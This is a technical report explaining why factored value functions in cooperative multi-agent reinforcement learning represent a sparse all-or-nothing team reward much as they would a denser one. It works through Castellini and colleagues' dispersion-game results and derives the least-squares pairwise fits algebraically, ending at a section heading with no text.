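# Sparse team rewards: why learners represent an all-or-nothing reward as if it were a denser one

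## What is an all-or-nothing team reward, and how does a learner store its value?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent chooses actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. In the cooperative case, all agents receive the same reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives a city's traffic signals and the interacting parts of a factory as examples.

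Often a team earns its reward only if every agent gets its part right. To choose well, a learner needs to estimate the value of each combination of choices, but a large team has far too many combinations to estimate each one separately. Designers therefore build the estimate from small parts, each covering one agent or a few. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks that build estimates this way on a reward given only for complete success. The resulting estimates resembled estimates for a reward that is also given for near misses. They repeated the observation within a wider set of experiments in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021).

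### The game and its rewards

The simplest setting for the effect is a one-shot cooperative game. The n agents each choose one action from a short list, all at the same time, and the game ends. Their choices together form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Every agent receives the same team reward, a single number R(a), and the team's goal is to find the joint action with the highest reward.

Real tasks usually have many steps, so a one-shot game is a drastic simplification. Castellini and colleagues defend it by arguing that a value function that cannot represent the rewards of a one-shot game will do at least as badly when the task has many steps, although success in a one-shot game does not guarantee success in longer tasks.

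Even in this small game, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. With two actions each, six agents have 2⁶ = 64 joint actions, twelve have 2¹² = 4,096, and twenty have more than a million.

Now take a crew of six technicians and a pump with six broken parts. Each technician is responsible for one part and either repairs it or does not, and the pump runs only if all six parts work. One customer pays 6 for a running pump and nothing otherwise. That is a sparse, or all-or-nothing, reward: zero except for the few joint actions that fully succeed, here one in 64. Another customer pays 1 for every repaired part, so that five repairs earn 5. That is a dense reward, which also pays, in part, for joint actions that come close. Both customers want the same thing, and the best joint action is the same under either contract. (Engineers call such a pump a series system. Bhustali,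 Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, analyse a two-part version, with repair costs added, as a test of learners that store values in small parts.)

Sparse rewards are common partly because they are easy to write down. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) uses a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else because this requires no knowledge beyond the task specification. To write a dense reward, the designer must also decide how much a near miss is worth.

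### Why sparse team rewards are hard to learn from

One difficulty is that the learner rarely sees a success. If the six technicians each flip a coin, the pump runs once in 64 attempts on average. With twelve technicians and twelve parts, it runs once in 4,096. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tests its method on teams of rovers that must observe a point of interest together and are rewarded only at the end of each episode. Coordination gets harder as a point requires more rovers. *MIR* (2025) attributes the same difficulty to the number of states and actions, which grows exponentially with team size.

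A shared reward also makes it hard to assign credit. When the pump fails, all six technicians receive zero, though five of them may have done their jobs. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) calls the assignment of credit from one shared reward under-determined, because the reward alone isn't enough to work out who earned it. Sunehag and colleagues describe the consequences for learning. An agent can receive a reward that came entirely from a teammate's behaviour. It can also become "lazy", like the weaker of two footballers, who stops shooting because the team scores less whenever she tries. Credit is especially hard to divide when success is all-or-nothing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of two agents who produce 10 together and nothing alone. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an agent's contribution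 over every order in which the team could assemble, gives each of them 5. Another rule, which needs less computation, credits each agent with what the team would lose by its absence. That gives each agent 10, for a total credit of 20 from a reward of 10.

The remaining difficulty persists even when both of these are resolved. A learner may have tried every joint action thousands of times and know the exact reward for each, yet still be unable to store those rewards because the form of its value function cannot represent them. Garrido-Merchán classes this failure as representational rather than statistical, and no amount of data corrects it. This report focuses mainly on this failure, which depends entirely on how the learner stores values.

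### Ways to store a value

A value function is the learner's estimate of the reward for each joint action or, in a task with many steps, of the total reward that will follow. In the one-shot game, the value function Q(a) should be as close as possible to R(a).

A joint learner has a separate output for every joint action, so it can store any reward. But it has to learn each output from examples of that joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

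At the other extreme, an additive learner's value function is a sum of one term per agent, Q(a) = q₁(a₁) + … + qₙ(aₙ), where each term depends only on that agent's own action. Sunehag and colleagues introduced this design for deep networks as value-decomposition networks, or VDN. After training, the agents can act separately without searching through the joint actions, because the sum is highest when each agent picks the action that maximizes its own term. The design is still in use. Bhustali and colleagues include VDN among the nine algorithms they compare, and Deshmukh and colleagues fit the same additive form to the rewards of teams of language models.

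Between the extremes lie value functions made of factors. A factor is a small group of agents whose joint choice gets its own term. A factor of two agents with two actions each has four entries, one for each combination of their choices, and a factor of three has eight. Castellini and colleagues compare three ways of forming the groups:

- In a random partition, chance divides the team into groups, and every agent belongs to exactly one.
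- With overlapping factors, chance picks a fixed number of different groups (as many as there are agents), and every agent belongs to at least one.
- A complete factorization has a factor for every possible group of the chosen size. With groups of two this is a pairwise learner, whose value function is a sum of one term for every pair of agents.

The following counts assume two actions per agent and follow directly from these definitions.

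| Value function | Entries, 6 agents | Entries, 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 24 |
| Random partition, pairs | 12 | 24 |
| Random partition, triples | 16 | 32 |
| Overlapping, pairs | 24 | 48 |
| Overlapping, triples | 48 | 96 |
| Complete, pairs | 60 | 264 |
| Complete, triples | 160 | 1,760 |
| Joint learner | 64 | 4,096 |

For six agents, the complete set of triples cannot represent every possible reward, even though it has 160 entries and there are only 64 joint actions. The triples share members, so many different settings of the entries produce identical sums. Only 42 quantities can vary independently, while an arbitrary reward over 64 joint actions needs 64. Complete pairs have 22 independent quantities, and the additive learner has 7.

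Other designs combine the terms by more flexible rules than addition. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) describes the additive assumption as a significant limit on what a value function can represent.

### Two ways to train the terms

With the factors fixed, Castellini and colleagues test two rules for what each term should learn to predict. Here qₑ(aₑ) is the term for factor e, aₑ is the joint choice of the agents in that factor, and m is the number of factors.

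Under the factored Q-function rule, training adjusts all the terms together so that their sum predicts the reward. For each sampled joint action a, the loss that training reduces is

L = ½ (R(a) − Σₑ qₑ(aₑ))²

and the finished estimate is the sum, Q(a) = Σₑ qₑ(aₑ). With one agent per factor this is VDN. A single term has no meaning of its own here. Add 5 to every entry of one agent's term, subtract 5 from every entry of another's, and nothing changes.

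Under the mixture of experts, each term tries to predict the whole reward by itself, without regard to the others:

Lₑ = ½ (R(a) − qₑ(aₑ))²

The finished estimate is the average, Q(a) = (1/m) Σₑ qₑ(aₑ). With one agent per factor this is independent Q-learning, the older approach in which every agent learns as if it were alone. (The 2019 paper prints the average with a division by the number of agents, and the 2021 paper divides by the number of factors. For six agents and all fifteen pairs the older formula would inflate every estimate two and a half times.)

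### An example with two agents

The problem appears even in the smallest case, where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the team earns 1 if both choose 1 and nothing otherwise. The sampling distribution is how often each joint action occurs in the training data. Here it is uniform, the simplest kind, so all four joint actions occur equally often.

An additive learner trained by the factored rule heads for the least-squares fit: of all the functions it can express, the one with the smallest average squared error over the sampled joint actions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived a formula for it, which holds whenever the agents' choices in the data are independent and every joint action has some chance of occurring. In a one-shot game the formula reads

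qᵢ(aᵢ) = (average reward when agent i chooses aᵢ) − ((n − 1)/n) × (average reward overall)

up to constants that cancel in the sum. When an agent chooses 1, its partner also chooses 1 half the time, so the average reward is 1/2. When it chooses 0 the average is 0. The overall average is 1/4, and n is 2. The term for action 1 is therefore 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8, and the term for action 0 is 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. Adding the two agents' terms gives the estimates in the third column below.

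| Choices | Reward | Factored Q-function | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The near misses have an estimated value of 0.25, although their reward is always 0. To bring the estimate for full success closer to 1, training has to raise each agent's term for action 1, and that term is also part of the estimate for the joint action in which only that agent chose 1. The estimate ends up rising by 0.5 for each agent that chooses 1, as it would for a dense reward that gave 0.5 per agent.

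Garrido-Merchán gives a quick check that works for any game of this size. In an additive function, the estimates for "both 0" and "both 1" must have the same sum as the estimates for the two mixed cases. Here, one pair of rewards sums to 1 and the other to 0. No additive function can remove this mismatch of 1, so the least-squares fit spreads it evenly over the four joint actions, with an error of 0.25 in each.

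In the mixture of experts, shown in the last column, each term learns the plain average reward for its own action, 1/2 or 0, and the estimate is the average of the two terms. The estimate for the near misses is again 0.25, but the estimate for full success is only 0.5, half its true value.

### Error and ranking

Both columns rank the successful joint action highest, so a team that picks the action with the highest estimate earns the full reward. But the additive fit gives the wrong value for every joint action. Castellini and colleagues assess ranking and accuracy separately. The ranking concerns only whether the estimates put the joint actions in the right order. The mean squared error, which is the average of (R(a) − Q(a))² over all joint actions, measures how far the estimates are from the true rewards.

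A correct ranking of the joint actions does not guarantee a small error, or vice versa. Adding 100 to every estimate makes the error enormous but leaves the order unchanged. The opposite case, a small error with a poor ranking, matters more for sparse rewards. If one joint action in 4,096 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a value function that is zero everywhere has a mean squared error of about 0.0002 but cannot help a learner choose an action. In real training runs, too, the method with the smaller error can rank actions less accurately. Castellini and colleagues tested the dense version of a game in which six agents must split evenly between two options. Complete pairs trained as a mixture of experts had an error of 0.55 and ranked all 64 joint actions correctly, while overlapping triples trained by the factored rule had an error of only 0.19 but ranked 47 correctly on average.

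For a single choice, the learner's estimates mainly need to rank the best action first. The size of their errors matters when the estimates are also used for something else, as in tasks with several steps, where the learner judges an early move by its own estimate of what comes next. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example. One agent first chooses between a safe state, which gives a reward of 7 whatever the team does there, and a risky state, which gives 8 if both agents then choose the right action, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Under uniform sampling, the least-squares additive fit for the risky state estimates these rewards as 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. The fit ranks the outcomes correctly, but its highest estimate is below 7, so a learner that relies on it chooses the safe state and never gets the 8.

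## What did networks learn from the sparse and the dense version of one game?

Castellini and colleagues made their observation in a dispersion game, in which a team does well by spreading out. They give the example of a town with two equally popular pubs, neither of which has room for everyone, so the evening goes best if half the town goes to each. In the experiment, six agents each choose option 0 or option 1, and the best outcome is for three agents to choose each option.

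Work on coordination had mostly dealt with cases where people succeed by doing the same thing, such as going to the same meeting place. Alpern and Reyniers (2002), in *Spatial dispersion as a dynamic coordination problem*, instead studied goals that people can reach only by acting differently. They showed how identical agents who cannot communicate can still spread out gradually. Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002), in *Dispersion Games*, formally defined this class of games. They started from the anti-coordination game, where two agents do best by choosing different options, and extended it to any number of agents and actions. Their examples include sharing a computing load between machines and dividing roles within a team of robots.

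The version with six agents is a hard case for value functions made of small parts, because whether an agent's choice is right depends entirely on what the others do. The agents also get only one attempt, so they cannot spread out gradually.

### Two rewards for the same goal

The dense version pays the team the size of its smaller group. Writing #0 and #1 for the number of agents that choose each option,

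R(a) = n − max(#0, #1)

The sparse version pays only for a perfect split:

R(a) = n/2 if #0 = #1, and 0 otherwise

(With an odd number of agents the sparse version never pays anything.) For six agents, the two formulas give these rewards:

| Split | Joint actions | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 4–2 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 5–1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| 6–0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions have the same 20 best joint actions and the same top reward. They differ only in how they reward the 42 joint actions that come more or less close to the best ones.

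Twenty of the 64 joint actions earn this all-or-nothing reward, so agents who flip coins succeed almost a third of the time, while the six technicians with their pump succeed on average once in 64 attempts. The experiment is therefore not much of a test of how hard it is to find a rare success, which makes it a cleaner test of whether a learner can store the reward after finding it.

### Training the networks

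Each factor had its own neural network, with one hidden layer of 16 units and one output for every combination of its agents' choices. The joint learner was a single network of the same kind, with 64 outputs. The input was constant because a one-shot game has no changing state.

With a constant input, each output amounts to one adjustable number. A larger hidden layer or more layers might change how training proceeds, but the factors alone determine which value functions the outputs can add up to. In preliminary experiments, Castellini and colleagues tried two and three hidden layers and found no improvement.

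Every learner trained on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, using RMSprop, a common variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Each of the 64 joint actions comes up about 1,560 times, and in the sparse game over 31,000 of the examples carry the reward, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain errors in this game. Each experiment ran 10 times with new random starting weights, and with newly drawn groups for the random partitions and the overlapping factors. The published figures are averages over the 10 runs.

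Castellini and colleagues sampled actions uniformly so that they could examine the whole value function and not just its highest point. In most reinforcement learning, the learner's own estimates influence which actions it tries next, and so which data it gets. They tried that kind of sampling only on the dense version of the game. The sparse result comes from evenly spread data in a game with no states and no later steps, so it doesn't show what happens when a learner's early mistakes shape its later experience.

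### Errors and rankings

The 2019 paper shows results for the sparse game only in a chart, and its table covers only the dense version. The numbers for both versions come from the 2021 paper, where Castellini and colleagues report the mean squared error and how many of the 20 perfect splits the estimates rank as optimal. All rows below use the factored rule except the joint learner and the two marked as mixtures of experts.

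| Learner | Error, dense | Error, sparse | Optimal found, dense | Optimal found, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20 | 20 |
| Additive | 0.62 | 1.93 | 5 | 7 |
| Random partition, pairs | 0.52 | 1.83 | 8 | 8 |
| Random partition, triples | 0.41 | 1.72 | 10 | 11 |
| Overlapping, pairs | 0.41 | 1.72 | 10 | 10 |
| Overlapping, triples | 0.19 | 1.52 | 13 | 12 |
| Complete pairs | 0.09 | 1.41 | 20 | 20 |
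| Complete triples | 0.09 | 1.41 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixture of experts, single agents | 0.62 | 1.93 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixture of experts, complete pairs | 0.55 | 1.87 | 20 | 20 |

The joint learner learns both versions easily, so at this size, a learner that can represent a sparse team reward can also learn it.

The additive learner learned almost nothing beyond the average reward, which over all 64 joint actions is 2.06 in the dense game and 0.94 in the sparse one. Its errors, 0.62 in the dense game and 1.93 in the sparse one, are exactly those of a value function that gives every joint action this average. Its rankings are also no better than chance. A random ordering of the joint actions would put about 6 of the perfect splits in the top 20 on average, and the additive learner put 5 there in one game and 7 in the other. The same is true of the mixture of experts with single agents. When the other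 agents choose at random, both of an agent's options have the same average reward, so a term that depends on one agent can't capture any difference in reward.

This failure occurs in both versions, so sparsity doesn't cause it. The sparse reward makes a visible difference only for learners that can represent some of the game's structure.

The difference is clearest with complete pairs, whose error is 0.09 in the dense game and 1.41 in the sparse game. Using complete triples instead changes neither error. Yet complete pairs rank all 20 perfect splits highest in both games, so a team that picks the joint action with the highest estimate earns the full reward of 3 in either game.

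For complete pairs, the published average squared error of the sparse estimates on the 20 perfect splits alone is 2.25, so they typically miss the reward of 3 by 1.5. Subtracting the error on these splits from the total leaves an average squared error of about 1 on the 44 failures, where the estimates should all be 0 but are typically off by about 1.

Complete pairs trained as a mixture of experts learn even flatter values. In the sparse game, their typical error on a perfect split is about 2.03, so they estimate its reward at roughly 0.97, barely above the average reward of 0.94. They still rank all 20 perfect splits highest.

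### Pairs against triples

A network that uses a random partition can estimate rewards inaccurately and still lead the team to a good choice. With a partition into three pairs, the network finds only 8 of the 20 perfect splits. But Castellini and colleagues found that, with this partition, a team that picks the joint action with the highest estimate loses no reward in either game.

The term for a pair can store the fact that its two agents do better when they choose differently. If all three pairs split one and one, the team splits three and three. This can happen in 2³ = 8 ways. The learner finds these 8 perfect splits and misses the other 12, which it doesn't need.

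A partition into two triples has a lower error in both games, but its top choice is worse. Each group of three can learn to split two and one, but the sum of the groups' terms cannot express that they must split in opposite directions. If both groups send two agents to option 0, the result is a 4–2 split. Only half of the 36 ways to combine two such groups give a perfect 3–3 split. In the sparse game, the average loss was 1.80. A wrong choice in that game loses 3 and a right one loses nothing, so the top choice failed in six of the 10 runs. In the dense game, the average loss was only 0.60, because a 4–2 split still earns 2.

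### The resemblance

Castellini and colleagues plotted the estimates as bar charts, with one bar for each joint action. The bars for the sparse game were far from the true rewards and looked like those for the dense game. Castellini and colleagues wrote that the sparsity "fools the representations into being similar to those of the non-sparse version".

They give no number for the resemblance, and their ranking measures could hardly reveal it. In the sparse game all 44 failures have the same true reward, 0, so a learner gets a perfect score of 64 correctly ranked joint actions if it ranks the 20 successes above them. It can rate a 4–2 split well above a 6–0 split, as the dense reward does, without lowering its score. Complete pairs get a perfect score in this game, although their errors show that they don't value all the failures at 0.

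The table of errors does show a trace of the resemblance, however. Under both training rules, the error of every learner built from factors is between 1.31 and 1.33 higher in the sparse game than in the dense one. This includes the additive learner, which learned next to nothing, and complete pairs, which ranked everything correctly. The error of the constant estimate is also 1.31 higher, so each learner improves on that estimate by about as much in one game as in the other. Complete pairs, for instance, have an error 0.53 lower than the constant estimate's in the dense game and 0.52 lower in the sparse game.

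The learners reduced the error by 0.53 in both games, which is most of the removable error in the dense game but little more than a quarter of it in the sparse game. We would expect this if they learned the same pattern in both games and could not learn anything that sets the sparse reward apart from the dense one. Together with the charts, the equal gains are fairly strong evidence that the patterns are the same, though equal gains alone don't prove it.

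This finding comes from only one pair of games, though. The other games in the two papers have no sparse and dense versions to compare, and the tests with larger teams use only the dense dispersion game. Later research mostly took up the method rather than this finding. Castellini and colleagues write that *Deep Coordination Graphs*, by Boehmer and colleagues, extended their own 2019 work to tasks with many steps, with good results, but did not systematically analyse the value functions that the networks learned.

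Castellini and colleagues write that the poor fit is "possibly due to" sparsity, because the networks have to produce very different values from the same outputs. For example, the entry for two agents who choose differently is part of the estimate for many 3–3 splits and many 4–2 splits. Those estimates should be 3 and 2 in the dense game but 3 and 0 in the sparse game, so largely the same entries have to produce a much greater difference. This plausibly explains why the sparse estimates are worse. It doesn't explain why they resemble the estimates for the dense reward, since shared entries could also distort them in other ways.

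## Why does the estimate for the sparse reward take the shape of the dense one?

For a pairwise learner, the two estimates are the same function apart from a constant. This follows from the definitions of the two dispersion games and agrees with the errors that Castellini and colleagues measured in trained networks.

### What happens to one pair

Take any two of the six agents and let the other four choose at random. Those four have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations of choices. How often the whole team reaches each split depends on whether the first two agents chose differently or alike:

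| Split of the team | Pair chose differently | Pair chose alike |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 6 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 4–2 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| 5–1 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| 6–0 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

In the sparse game, the average reward is 1.125 if the two chose differently and 0.75 if they chose alike. In the dense game, the averages are 2.25 and 1.875. The gap between choosing differently and choosing alike is 0.375 in both games.

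The dense game also rewards near misses, but those rewards cancel when we compare a pair that chooses differently with a pair that chooses alike. In every 16 outcomes, the pair that chooses differently gets one more 4–2 split, worth 2 in the dense game, and two fewer 5–1 splits, worth 1 each. It also gets two more perfect splits, worth 3 each in either game, so its average reward is higher by 6/16, or 0.375, in both.

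Besides the overall average reward, this gap turns out to be the only thing about either game that affects what a pairwise learner stores.

### From the gap to the whole estimate

With uniform sampling, training by the factored rule approaches the least-squares fit. Castellini and colleagues note that predicting how accurately a set of factors will represent a game amounts to predicting the result of a linear regression, and that no method does this in advance. That is true when the reward is unknown. Here the whole reward function is known and the sampling is uniform, so the regression can be solved in a few lines of algebra.

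Write xᵢ = −1 if agent i chooses option 0 and xᵢ = +1 if it chooses option 1. For every group of agents, form the product of their x's. O'Donnell (2021), a textbook on functions of two-valued inputs, proves the facts that the calculation needs:

- Any reward function is a weighted sum of these products, with exactly one possible set of weights. (The empty group has the product 1, and its weight is the average reward.)
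- Under uniform sampling, the weight of a product is the average of the reward times that product.
- Different products are orthogonal, which means that multiplying two of them together gives 0 on average.
- A function is a sum of terms that each depend on at most k agents exactly when all its products involve at most k agents.

Because the products are orthogonal, dropping some of them does not change the best weights for the others. So to get the least-squares fit for pairs, we keep the weights for groups of up to two agents and delete the rest. With six agents, this leaves one constant, six weights for single agents and fifteen for pairs, which are the 22 independent quantities of complete pairs. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) gives the formula for groups of any size.

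The single-agent weights are zero in both games, since each agent's two options earn the same on average. For a pair, the product is +1 if the two agents chose alike and −1 if they chose differently. Its weight is therefore the average reward for choosing alike minus the average for choosing differently, divided by two. This is (1.875 − 2.25)/2 = −0.1875 in the dense game and (0.75 − 1.125)/2 = −0.1875 in the sparse game.

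Neither reward depends on which agents choose which option, so all fifteen pairs have this weight. It remains to add up the fifteen products. Let d be the number of agents who would have to switch to make the split even: 0 for a 3–3 split, 1 for 4–2, 2 for 5–1 and 3 for 6–0. The sum of the products is then 2d² − 3. Multiplying by −0.1875 and adding the average reward (2.0625 in the dense game, 0.9375 in the sparse one) gives the two fits:

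Dense: Q(a) = 2.625 − 0.375d²

Sparse: Q(a) = 1.5 − 0.375d²

| Split | Joint actions | Dense reward | Dense fit | Sparse reward | Sparse fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 20 | 3 | 2.625 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4–2 | 30 | 2 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.125 |
| 5–1 | 12 | 1 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–0 | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.875 |

The two fits differ by 1.125 in every row, which is the difference between the two average rewards. Each fit is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance from an even split. Such a curve falls slowly near its peak and faster further out, so it cannot drop from 3 to 0 in one step and then stay flat. In the sparse game, the estimate for a 4–2 split is three quarters of the estimate for an even split, although a 4–2 split earns nothing. The estimate for a 5–1 split is exactly right, at 0. The estimate for a 6–0 split is negative, although the game has no negative rewards.

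Strictly speaking, the sparse estimate has the shape of the dense *estimate*, which is more curved than the dense reward. Surprisingly, the sparse estimate is still closer to the dense reward (mean squared distance 1.36) than to the sparse reward the learner trained on (1.41).

### Comparison with the trained networks

The least-squares fits have mean squared errors of 0.094 in the dense game and 1.406 in the sparse one. Castellini and colleagues report 0.09 and 1.41 for complete pairs. On the 20 perfect splits alone, the fits have errors of 0.141 and 2.25, and they report 0.14 and 2.25. The networks had evidently reached the least-squares fit, so more training would not have improved the sparse estimates.

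The same calculation accounts for the other learners that use the factored rule. Each pair of agents that shares at least one factor lowers the squared error by 0.1875², or about 0.035, in either game. To predict a learner's error, we only need to count those pairs:

| Learner | Pairs covered | Dense error, computed | Dense error, reported | Sparse error, computed | Sparse error, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
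| Additive | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| Random partition, pairs | 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| Random partition, triples | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Overlapping, pairs | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Overlapping, triples | about 12 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.51 | 1.52 |
| Complete, pairs | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Complete, triples | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The row for overlapping triples gives an average because chance decides which pairs the triples cover, and the reported figures come from only 10 draws. The gap between the two games is about the same for all of these learners because each one removes the same quantity from both errors. The gap is therefore the difference between the variances of the two rewards, 1.3125.

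A learner with only three pairs stores less of the pattern, but it still stores the same pattern in both games, plus a constant. So the resemblance doesn't depend on having every pair.

### Why triples add nothing

Complete triples do no better than complete pairs, although they have 42 independent quantities instead of 22. The 20 additional quantities are the weights for products of three agents, which are all zero in these games.

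The estimate takes this shape because the reward is symmetric. If all six agents switch to their other option, a 4–2 split becomes a 2–4 split and the reward stays the same. The switch changes the sign of every x, so a product of two agents keeps its value because the sign changes cancel, but a product of three changes sign. Each joint action with a positive product of three therefore has a counterpart with the same reward and a negative product, so the average of reward times product is zero. O'Donnell gives as an exercise the general rule that a function that stays the same when all its inputs change sign has no products of odd size, including products of one.

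Triples help only by covering more pairs. Six overlapping triples cover about twice as many pairs as six overlapping pairs. Once every pair has a factor, triples add nothing, and a group needs at least four agents to help further.

Using triples instead of pairs can even make the estimate worse if training is short. With twelve agents, complete triples and complete pairs again have the same best fit. Yet in the twelve-agent dense game, Castellini and colleagues report an error of 0.20 for triples and 0.17 for pairs. The learner using pairs ranked all 924 perfect splits as optimal, while the one using triples ranked an average of 774 as optimal. Since both can represent the same best fit, the triples must have done worse because training had not yet reached it.

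### How much of the reward do pairs capture?

The variance of a reward is its average squared deviation from its mean. O'Donnell shows that it equals the sum of the squared weights of all products except the constant, so we can split it into parts according to the number of agents in each product.

The fifteen pair weights contribute 15 × 0.1875² = 0.527 in both games. The total variance is 0.621 in the dense game and 1.934 in the sparse one. Pairs therefore capture 85% of the variance of the dense reward but only 27% of the variance of the sparse reward. Products of four and six agents make up the rest:

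| Agents in the product | Share of dense variance | Share of sparse variance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 27% |
| 4 | 9% | 27% |
| 6 | 6% | 45% |

Almost half of the sparse reward's variance is in the single product that involves the whole team, which is roughly what "all or nothing" means in terms of products.

These shares quantify the resemblance in the bar charts. The correlation between a least-squares fit and its target is the square root of the share of variance the fit captures, and adding a constant does not change a correlation. The pairwise estimate for the sparse game has a correlation of 0.92 with the dense reward but only 0.52 with the sparse reward.

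The same thing can happen with any function on inputs of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if most of a function's variance lies in products of many inputs, an approximation that keeps products of only a few will capture very little of it, even if the function is simple in another sense. The sparse dispersion reward is a good example of such a function, since its rule can be stated in half a sentence.

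Pairs remain the usual compromise. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves that some cooperative tasks have optimal values that no finite collection of pairwise terms can represent, but notes that designers still typically avoid larger groups because they require more computation.

### A proof for every even number of agents

With six agents, the rewards for near misses canceled. They cancel for every even team size n, although for larger teams this is easier to prove another way.

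Take a pair of agents again, and suppose that k of the other n − 2 agents choose option 1. Let r(j) be the reward when j agents in total choose option 1. If both agents in the pair choose 0, the reward is r(k). If one of them chooses 1 it is r(k + 1), and if both do it is r(k + 2). The second difference of the reward is

r(k + 2) − 2r(k + 1) + r(k)

It measures how much the effect of one agent's switch depends on what its partner does. It is zero if the effects of the two agents' switches simply add together.

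The pair's weight is a quarter of the average second difference over the other agents' choices, which follows from two formulas in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007). Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf interaction index and use it to measure how strongly the players in a group interact. The least-squares problem behind it is older than these learners. Marichal and Mathonet credit Hammer and Holzman with studying it first and Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens with solving it explicitly.

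What remains is to compute the average for each game. Let p be the probability that the other n − 2 agents split evenly.

In the **dense game**, the reward r(j) rises by 1 with each additional agent until j = n/2, then falls by 1 with each agent after that. The second difference is 0 except at the peak, where k + 1 = n/2, so the others have split evenly. There it equals (n/2 − 1) − 2(n/2) + (n/2 − 1) = −2, so the average is −2p.

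**Sparse game.** The reward is a single spike of height n/2 at j = n/2, and it can appear in any of the three places in the formula:

- If the others split evenly, the spike is in the middle and the second difference is −2 × n/2 = −n. This has probability p.
- If n/2 of the others choose option 1, the team reaches a perfect split when both agents in the pair choose 0. The second difference is +n/2.
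- If n/2 − 2 of the others choose option 1, the team needs both agents in the pair to choose 1. The second difference is again +n/2.

The last two cases each have probability p(1 − 2/n), by the ratio of neighbouring binomial coefficients. The average is

−np + 2 × (n/2) × p(1 − 2/n) = −np + np − 2p = −2p

The averages are equal, so every pair has weight −p/2 in both games. Single agents have weight zero by the symmetry argument. For every even n, the two pairwise fits can therefore differ only in their constant. For six agents, p is 6/16, so −p/2 is −0.1875, the value found above.

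The last line depends on the height of the spike. If the reward for a perfect split were not n/2, the sparse weights would grow or shrink in proportion, and the fits would have the same kind of curve but a different steepness.

For twelve agents, p is 252/1,024, or about 0.246. In the dense game, the computed errors are 1.17 for the average reward alone and 0.17 for complete pairs, matching the published figures. There is no published sparse experiment of this size, but the calculation applies there too. Pairs would capture 86% of the variance in the dense reward and 16% in the sparse one. The sparse estimate would be about 2.09 for a perfect split, which earns a reward of 6, and 1.85 for a 7–5 split, which earns nothing. In general, the estimates for a perfect split and a split one agent away from it differ by exactly p. As the team grows, p shrinks while the true difference, n/2, increases.

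### The mixture of experts

Under the mixture of experts, each pair's term converges to the average reward for each combination of its two agents' choices. In the sparse game, these averages are the 1.125 and 0.75 found above. The final estimate is the mean of all fifteen terms.

A 3–3 split has nine pairs that differ and six that match, so its estimate is (9 × 1.125 + 6 × 0.75)/15 = 0.975. The other splits have eight, five and zero pairs that differ:

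| Split | Pairs that differ | Estimate, dense | Estimate, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 9 | 2.1 | 0.975 |
| 4–2 | 8 | 2.075 | 0.95 |
| 5–1 | 5 | 2 | 0.875 |
| 6–0 | 0 | 1.875 | 0.75 |

The two columns again differ by 1.125 in every row. The curve has the same shape as under the factored rule but is 15 times flatter. Each term has the correct gap for its own pair, but averaging divides each pair's contribution by the number of terms. The computed errors, 0.55 and 1.87, match the published values.

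Complete triples help here, although they don't under the factored rule. Every pair belongs to four of the 20 triples, so averaging divides its contribution by only five. The computed errors fall to 0.43 in the dense game and 1.74 in the sparse one, the same values that Castellini and colleagues report.

A flat estimate can still rank the joint actions correctly, but small errors can change the ranking. With six agents and complete pairs, the estimates for a perfect split and a 4–2 split differ by 0.025, and the networks ranked all 20 perfect splits highest. With twelve agents, the computed difference is below 0.004. In the twelve-agent dense game, networks trained this way with complete pairs ranked an average of only 813 of the 924 perfect splits as optimal, although the exact averages would rank all of them correctly. With complete triples, the difference is three times as large, about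 0.011, and the networks ranked 920 as optimal. Small errors remaining after training are probably enough to explain the misses, though they would not matter under a steeper estimate.

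## When can a learner not tell a sparse reward from a dense one?

The pairwise estimates for the two dispersion games match because of a general property of least-squares fits. We can use this property to compare any two rewards for any set of factors without training a network.

### The condition

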